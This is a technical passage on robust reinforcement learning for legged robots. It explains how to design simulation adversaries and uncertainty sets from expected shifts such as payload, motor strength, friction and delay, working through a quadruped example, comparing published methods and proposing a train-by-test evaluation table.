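A designer seldom knows the exact errors in a simulator but usually knows which ones to expect. The robot will carry loads, its motors will wear, and some floors will be wet. Because an adversary covers an error only if it can reproduce the residual, a designer can work from such a list to an action space:

1. List the expected shifts and give each a range.
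2. Compute the residual of each shift. Start the nominal and the changed simulator in the same state, apply the same action, and subtract the next states. Repeat this over many states that a trained policy reaches in the changed simulator.
3. Note which parts of the state the residual changes, how large it gets, whether it depends on the state or the command, and how long it lasts.
4. Give the adversary the smallest action space that reproduces all these residuals.
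5. Train the policy, repeat step 2 with the final version, and test it on shifts left out of training.

The direction of the residual noted in step 3 determines where the adversary acts, and its size sets the limit on the disturbance. If the residual grows with the command, the adversary has to observe the command, and the limit should grow too. If the residual is constant, the adversary should choose its disturbance once per episode.

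For step 4, let $W(s)$ again be the set of shifts that the adversary can produce in state $s$. The part of the residual that it cannot reproduce has size

$$e(s,a)=\min_{w\in W(s)}\|\delta(s,a)-w\|.$$

Coverage holds where $e$ is zero. The designer can compare errors in angles with errors in speeds by first dividing each state variable by its usual variation.

The list does not have to include every simulator parameter. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) recommend starting with a few essential parameters, because the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, the length of a pendulum is critical for balancing it, but the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect on its motion. They also explain why body dimensions should stay fixed within an episode. If a simulator resizes stacked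 cubes, they overlap or lose contact, which creates movement that no real stack would show.

### A robot with an unknown payload

Suppose a 12-kilogram four-legged robot will carry an unknown load of 0 to 3 kilograms, fixed to the centre of its trunk. Its gait accelerates the trunk upwards at up to 5 m/s². A load of mass $m$ presses down on the trunk with a force of

$$m\,(g+a_z),$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $a_z$ is the trunk's upward acceleration. A 3-kilogram load therefore presses with up to 44 newtons. It presses with 29 newtons when the robot stands still and with nothing when the robot is in free fall. It also resists horizontal acceleration, so braking at 3 m/s² makes it push forwards with 9 newtons.

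A force adversary limited to 10 newtons covers a load of only about 0.7 kilograms at the highest acceleration, or 1 kilogram when the robot stands still. The required limit depends on the gait. If training produced a policy that landed harder, with an upward acceleration of 15 m/s², the 3-kilogram load would press down with 74 newtons. The procedure therefore repeats the calculation for the final policy.

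Raising the limit to 44 newtons in any direction covers the downward force but also allows loads that no payload produces. The adversary could push a standing robot sideways, or lift it with 44 newtons and take more than a third of the weight off its feet. It could also reverse the force at every step. Restricting the adversary to a constant downward force would not fix the problem, because 44 newtons on a standing robot corresponds to a payload of 4.5 kilograms.

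A parameter adversary chooses only the mass of the load, between 0 and 3 kilograms, and keeps it fixed for the whole episode. The simulator then computes the correct force at every acceleration.

If the load may sit off-centre, the adversary should choose its position too. A 3-kilogram load mounted 20 centimetres ahead of the trunk's centre tips the robot forwards with a torque of up to 9 newton-metres, adds 0.12 kg·m² to the rotational inertia about the trunk's centre, and moves the robot's centre of mass forwards by 4 centimetres. The simulator should compute all these effects from the load's mass and position. An adversary that set each one separately could create physically impossible robots, such as one whose centre of mass has moved while its weight and inertia have not. Muratore and colleagues say that most randomisation methods cannot guarantee physically plausible parameters.

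Ranges from an earlier project may not cover the load. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) lists ranges for the Unitree A1, which has a simulated mass of 12 kilograms. The ranges are 10 to 14 kilograms for the mass and 0.2 centimetres either way for the centre of mass. The off-centre load takes the robot outside both.

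### Motors, floors, sensors and gusts

The same reasoning applies to other shifts on this robot. The ranges for the motors and the delay come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Expected shift | How the residual behaves | What the adversary should change |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength, 80% to 120% | Acts at the joints, grows with the commanded torque, lasts all episode | One strength factor per motor, chosen once per episode |
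| Floor friction | Acts at the feet along the floor, mainly when a foot slips | The friction coefficient, chosen once per floor |
| Sensor noise | None, because the dynamics do not change | The readings, within the sensor's error |
| Sensor delay, up to 40 ms | None for the robot's true motion, but the policy sees an old state | The delay, chosen once per episode |
| Gusts | Push the trunk from outside, whatever the command, and vary during the episode | A horizontal force on the trunk |

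Their controller acted 33 times per second, so a delay of 40 milliseconds is longer than one control step.

A force adversary is the right choice for gusts and for people who bump into or pull on the robot. For gusts, the designer can set the force limit from the wind speed. A 15 m/s wind on 0.1 square metres of trunk pushes with about 14 newtons, if the drag coefficient is 1.

### Errors that nobody lists

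The main objection to this procedure is that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from the world, which is the reason Pinto and colleagues gave for using forces. Their example is a robot that learns to walk on carpet and then has to walk on ice. The puck-pushing tests on a real arm give the objection some support, because varying the time between actions, which a designer could easily overlook, mattered more than varying the link masses.

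Even with a complete list of what the adversary may change, the designer must still choose a range for each item. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the gains of the A1 robot's joint controllers over a wide range, the policy failed to learn even in simulation. With a narrow range, it learned but did not transfer to the robot.

But a force adversary also needs a list, in this case of the forces it may apply. Pinto and colleagues recognised that the space of all disturbances is too large to sample, so they chose the points where the adversary could push and limited its force. On Hopper, it could only push on the foot. They also recommended using knowledge of the task to aim the adversary at the controller's weak points. They added that the adversary can have "super-powers", such as suddenly changing a mass or a friction coefficient, because it exists only in simulation. Their objection to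 relying on a complete list of parameters therefore does not rule out an adversary that changes the parameters the designer knows about.

A *mixed adversary* follows this suggestion. On the four-legged robot, it could choose the payload once per episode and also push the trunk with up to 10 newtons at every step. The payload parameter would cover the large, known error, and the pushes would cover small, unlisted errors that act on the trunk. The benchmark of Gu and colleagues allows such combinations of per-episode and per-step disturbances.

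According to Muratore and colleagues, Tan and others (2018) successfully transferred a policy to a real four-legged robot. They first measured the robot's properties, then trained the policy with randomly drawn physical parameters and random forces while limiting what it observed. A learned adversary that both sets physical parameters and applies forces appears to be untested on hardware.

The mixed adversary has greater drawbacks because its two parts can combine. At the highest acceleration, a 3-kilogram payload and a 10-newton push together exert 54 newtons, as much as a 3.7-kilogram payload alone. The pushes also interfere with a policy that estimates its payload, because a steady 10-newton push on a standing robot has the same effect as an extra kilogram. The designer must tune two limits instead of one, and Muratore and colleagues call the adversary's power a sensitive setting even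 in the simpler case. In the earlier tests, policies trained against mixed observation and action attacks did worse under extreme parameter changes than policies trained against either attack alone.

### Sets estimated from data

Another reply is to let measurements determine the ranges. The designer records the real robot's movements and finds which parameter values $\theta$ could have produced them. If $q(\theta)$ is the resulting probability density, Zhang and colleagues suggest the uncertainty set

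$$\{\theta:\ q(\theta)>c\},$$

where $c$ is a cutoff. A lower cutoff includes less likely values and gives a more cautious policy.

An uncertainty set estimated from recordings can represent how errors occur together, which separate ranges cannot. Suppose a robot's mass lies between 10 and 14 kilograms and its motors have between 80% and 120% of their nominal strength. Its horizontal acceleration depends on the ratio of motor strength to mass. With separate ranges, a parameter adversary can combine the weakest motors with the heaviest body, which puts the acceleration 31% below its nominal value. If the ratio stays within 5% of its nominal value in the recordings, the estimated set excludes this combination but still allows a heavy robot with strong motors.

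*Likelihood-free inference* can estimate these combinations without a formula for the probability of the data. It runs the simulator with many parameter values to find which ones produce movements like the recorded ones. Muratore and colleagues report that methods that update the parameter distribution usually produce better policies on the real robot than methods that keep it fixed.

This takes time on the robot and puts it at some risk. Muratore and colleagues identify running half-trained policies on the robot as the most likely point of failure. One method they review also adds noise to the robot's actions to get more varied recordings, and that noise can be dangerous.

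Even with more data, the designer has to add the 0-to-3-kilogram payload by hand if the robot was empty during recording. If the simulator leaves out an effect, the fitting procedure may also attribute it to the wrong parameter. For example, it may account for gearbox friction by making the motor weaker. The fitted model may then match slow movements but fail on fast ones.

Estimated sets can also help in designing a mixed adversary. After fitting the parameters, the designer can compute the force that would explain each remaining difference between simulation and recording. If 99% of these forces are below 8 newtons, 8 newtons is a reasonable limit for the adversary's pushes. This limit reflects errors that nobody listed but that appeared in the robot's recordings.

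### Sets that need no list of parameters

Some methods build the uncertainty set automatically. Zhang and colleagues train only in the nominal simulator and subtract a penalty from each action's value. The penalty approximates how much the value could fall if the numbers $w$ that describe the next state were slightly wrong. In their experiments, $w$ describes a normal distribution centred on the recorded next state. The method therefore resembles a state adversary, although they present it as a set of parameters.

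They compared fixed sets with one whose shape depends on the learned values. The method computes how sensitive the value is to each component of $w$ and allows larger errors in the components that affect it more. In one example, a particle moves towards a target 4 units to the left and 3 units down, with a separate friction factor for each direction. The value is more sensitive to the horizontal factor, so the set is an ellipse with half-axes in the ratio 4 to 3. This concentrates training on the most harmful errors, which are not necessarily the most likely.

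The tests covered six simulated tasks with five seeds per method. At test time, the researchers varied one physical parameter at a time over a wide range. The scores below, out of 1,000, are 10th-percentile returns averaged over that range.

| Task and changed parameter | No penalty | Fixed set, L1 | Fixed set, L2 | Value-based set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing, pole length | 981 | 798 | 945 | 960 |
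| Four-legged walking, trunk density | 471 | 442 | 473 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking, floor friction | 684 | 777 | 768 | 970 |
| Four-legged running, floor friction | 654 | 633 | 624 | 537 |
| Four-legged running, joint damping | 367 | 324 | 692 | 664 |

L1 and L2 are two ways of measuring the total size of the error. The value-based set had the best average rank on four of the six tasks, tied for best on four-legged running and came second on two-legged walking. But under changed floor friction, it did better than plain training when the robot walked and worse when it ran. The designer set the penalty about seven times stronger for the walking task, which may explain part of this difference.

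Improvements also did not always come from the uncertainty set. When damping was changed in the running task, an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights scored 687, almost the same as the L2 set. On the real A1, the value-based method was enough for standing, but domain randomisation still did better at walking.

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show how a set with too many possibilities can distort a policy. They start from a common set in which, with probability $R$, the adversary can move the agent to any state at all. If $V$ is the expected future cost, the robust cost of an action is

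$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb E[V(s')]+\gamma R\max_{s'}V(s').$$

The first term is the immediate cost, and the second is the expected future cost when the adversary does not interfere. The last term is the cost of landing in the worst state anywhere, so it is the same for every state and action.

An agent crossing a grid beside a cliff is in much more danger at the edge than several rows away, but the last term adds the same amount in both places, so it gives the agent no reason to keep away from the edge. Since the run ends at the goal, the term acts as a penalty on every step, which may favour the short path along the cliff. In Hwang and Hong's experiment, the method that used this set failed to learn a path that was safe when some moves went wrong.

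They therefore let the adversary choose only among neighbouring states, those that some action could reach in one step under the nominal model. The last term is then large only near the cliff, and the agent learned a safer path. To find bad neighbours in large problems, they train a second, pessimistic agent that tries to raise the cost. This took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as plain DDPG on three MuJoCo tasks. Replacing the pessimistic agent with one that chose randomly gave similar performance, which suggests that excluding implausible states mattered more than finding the worst remaining one.

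This set can also be too small. When the nominal dynamics are deterministic, it allows the same transitions as the probabilistic action adversary of Tessler and colleagues, so it also leaves out the crosswind that blows an agent into a pit that no action leads to. Hwang and Hong motivate the set with the example of a drone that a gust pushes to a nearby position, but the set includes that position only if one of the drone's commands could have taken it there.

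### Choosing after training

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) postpone the choice until the policy is in use. They train a policy and a model of the dynamics without an adversary. At each step of the test, a planner uses the model to predict the results of several actions. An adversary shifts every predicted state, within a fixed distance, towards states with a lower value, and the planner picks the action that still does well. The planner stops predicting when several learned models disagree, because the predictions are then unreliable.

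The method made policies more robust to changes in torso mass and friction on Hopper, and to changes in damping and gear ratio on Reacher, a simulated arm. Planning without the adversary already helped considerably on Reacher, but it did not account for the gain on Hopper.

The designer still has to choose the uncertainty set, which here is a ball around each predicted state, with a radius of 0.06 on Hopper and 0.3 on Reacher. Herremans and colleagues tuned these radii by hand, raising them until performance in the undisturbed simulator collapsed and then adjusting the other settings. On Hopper, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but robustness declined at 0.12. Zhang and colleagues similarly increased their penalty until nominal performance dropped. Like the force caps in *UACER*, both rules depend on what the policy can tolerate, not on how heavy a payload will be.

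Postponing the choice makes it easier to revise. If the robot's owner fits a heavier battery, the designer can enlarge the set without retraining. But the robot has to plan at every step. On the fastest hardware tested, each Hopper decision took 0.09 seconds, while the simulated robot acts every 0.008 seconds. The method also has no formal guarantee, because its adversary minimises the value learned under normal conditions rather than the worst-case value.

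### A train-by-test table

A single test is not enough to judge what the training achieved, whichever adversary the designer chooses. Gu and colleagues observe that researchers usually build robust policies for one type of disruption and evaluate them in one-off environments. At a minimum, researchers should instead test every kind of training on every kind of shift and report the results. For the four-legged robot, the report could take the following form, where "seen" means that the training range includes the test shift.

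| Training | No change | 3 kg payload | Motors at 80% | Slippery floor | 14 N gusts | 40 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Random forces, 14 N | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen | Unseen |
| Force adversary, 14 N | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Seen | Unseen |
| Payload adversary | Seen | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
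| Payload, motor and friction adversary | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Mixed adversary | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Unseen |

In the finished report, each cell would also give the average return, the worst return over the tested range and the number of training seeds. Both returns are needed because a good average can hide total failure with the heaviest payloads. All rows should use the same learning algorithm and amount of training and tuning, and the designer should choose the settings without looking at the results in the unseen columns.

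The unseen cells measure transfer. If training against the force adversary beats unperturbed training in the payload column, it has helped with a changed mass. Comparing it with the row for random forces shows whether the adversary had to be learned. No row trains with a delay, so the delay column tests whether training against disturbances also protects against errors nobody listed, as Pinto and colleagues hoped. If the policy from unperturbed training already performs well under the delay, the designer needs a longer delay or a different shift for that column.
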